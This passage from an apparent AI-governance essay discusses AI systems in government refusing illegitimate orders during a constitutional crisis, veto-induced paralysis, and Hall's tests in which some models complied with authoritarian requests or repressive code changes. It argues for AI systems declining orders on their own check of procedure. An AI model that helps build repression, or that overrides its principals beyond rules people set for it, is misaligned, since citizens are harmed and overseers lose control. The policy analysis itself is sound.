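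The systems can refuse both orders at once without settling who is in command, because commanding the defence workforce does not entitle Adams to occupy parliament or Baker to arrest a rival. Sulla's officers could likewise refuse to march on Rome. Until the court decides, the systems can follow the rule already suggested for disputed laws and keep delivering supplies and guarding buildings while refusing anything that would be hard to reverse.

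If armed men attack parliament in the meantime, the guards will need to know how much force they may use. Somebody has to decide that before the crisis, because any new instruction during it would come from Adams or Baker.

### Would the vetoes stop the work?

People who want governments to use AI quickly may object that so many approvals and vetoes would cause paralysis, and they could. Suppose five officials can each halt an AI workforce, and each wrongly halts 1% of the actions they review. The chance that at least one of them stops a sound action is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 4.9%. They would wrongly stop about 490 actions a day if they reviewed 10,000, but only about one if they reviewed just the 20 that are hard to reverse.

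A halt should also expire, perhaps after a day, unless a court or committee confirms it. If Octavius's veto in 133 BC had lasted only a month, Gracchus would have had a good reason to wait.

Some drawbacks would remain under these rules. In a war, an enemy with fewer checks might act first. Forethought accepts that some of its proposals could slow a government's use of AI, and prefers safeguards that do not greatly reduce what the systems can do.

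### Does the judge become the ruler?

An AI system that refuses an order because it considers the order illegitimate has power over the person who gave it. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* sets out both sides of this problem. A private company's model might overrule an elected government, and a model often lacks the context to tell ordinary administration from repression. But a model that never considers whether an order is legitimate will serve anyone.

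In March 2026, Hall also tested how often models refuse by giving five of them 138 authoritarian scenarios. The Claude and GPT models resisted every direct request, while DeepSeek complied with nearly 80% of them. But when Hall asked for routine changes to software whose code made its repressive purpose plain, all five models complied almost every time. Newer models may do better, but a model cannot judge whether its work is legitimate if it does not notice what it is working on.

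Davidson argues that developers cannot avoid the question by staying neutral. Once a government has automated its army, the systems' designers will in effect have chosen beforehand what the systems do in a constitutional crisis, even if that is nothing. Smith (2025), in *Military Neutrality Is Fidelity*, offers a useful rule for human officers, which is that they should protect constitutional institutions and not supplant them.

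An AI system could be given the power to refuse orders but not to choose who rules. It could check whether an official had followed the required procedure and, if not, decline to act and report the problem to the court. It could not pick a different commander, as Cinna's soldiers did in 87 BC when they decided he was still consul.

A refusal can still affect who wins. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented something worse. But each commander decided for himself, while one software update could change every copy of a model overnight. A legislature should therefore publish the procedures that AI systems check, and neither the company that trains the systems nor the minister who commands them should be able to change those procedures alone.
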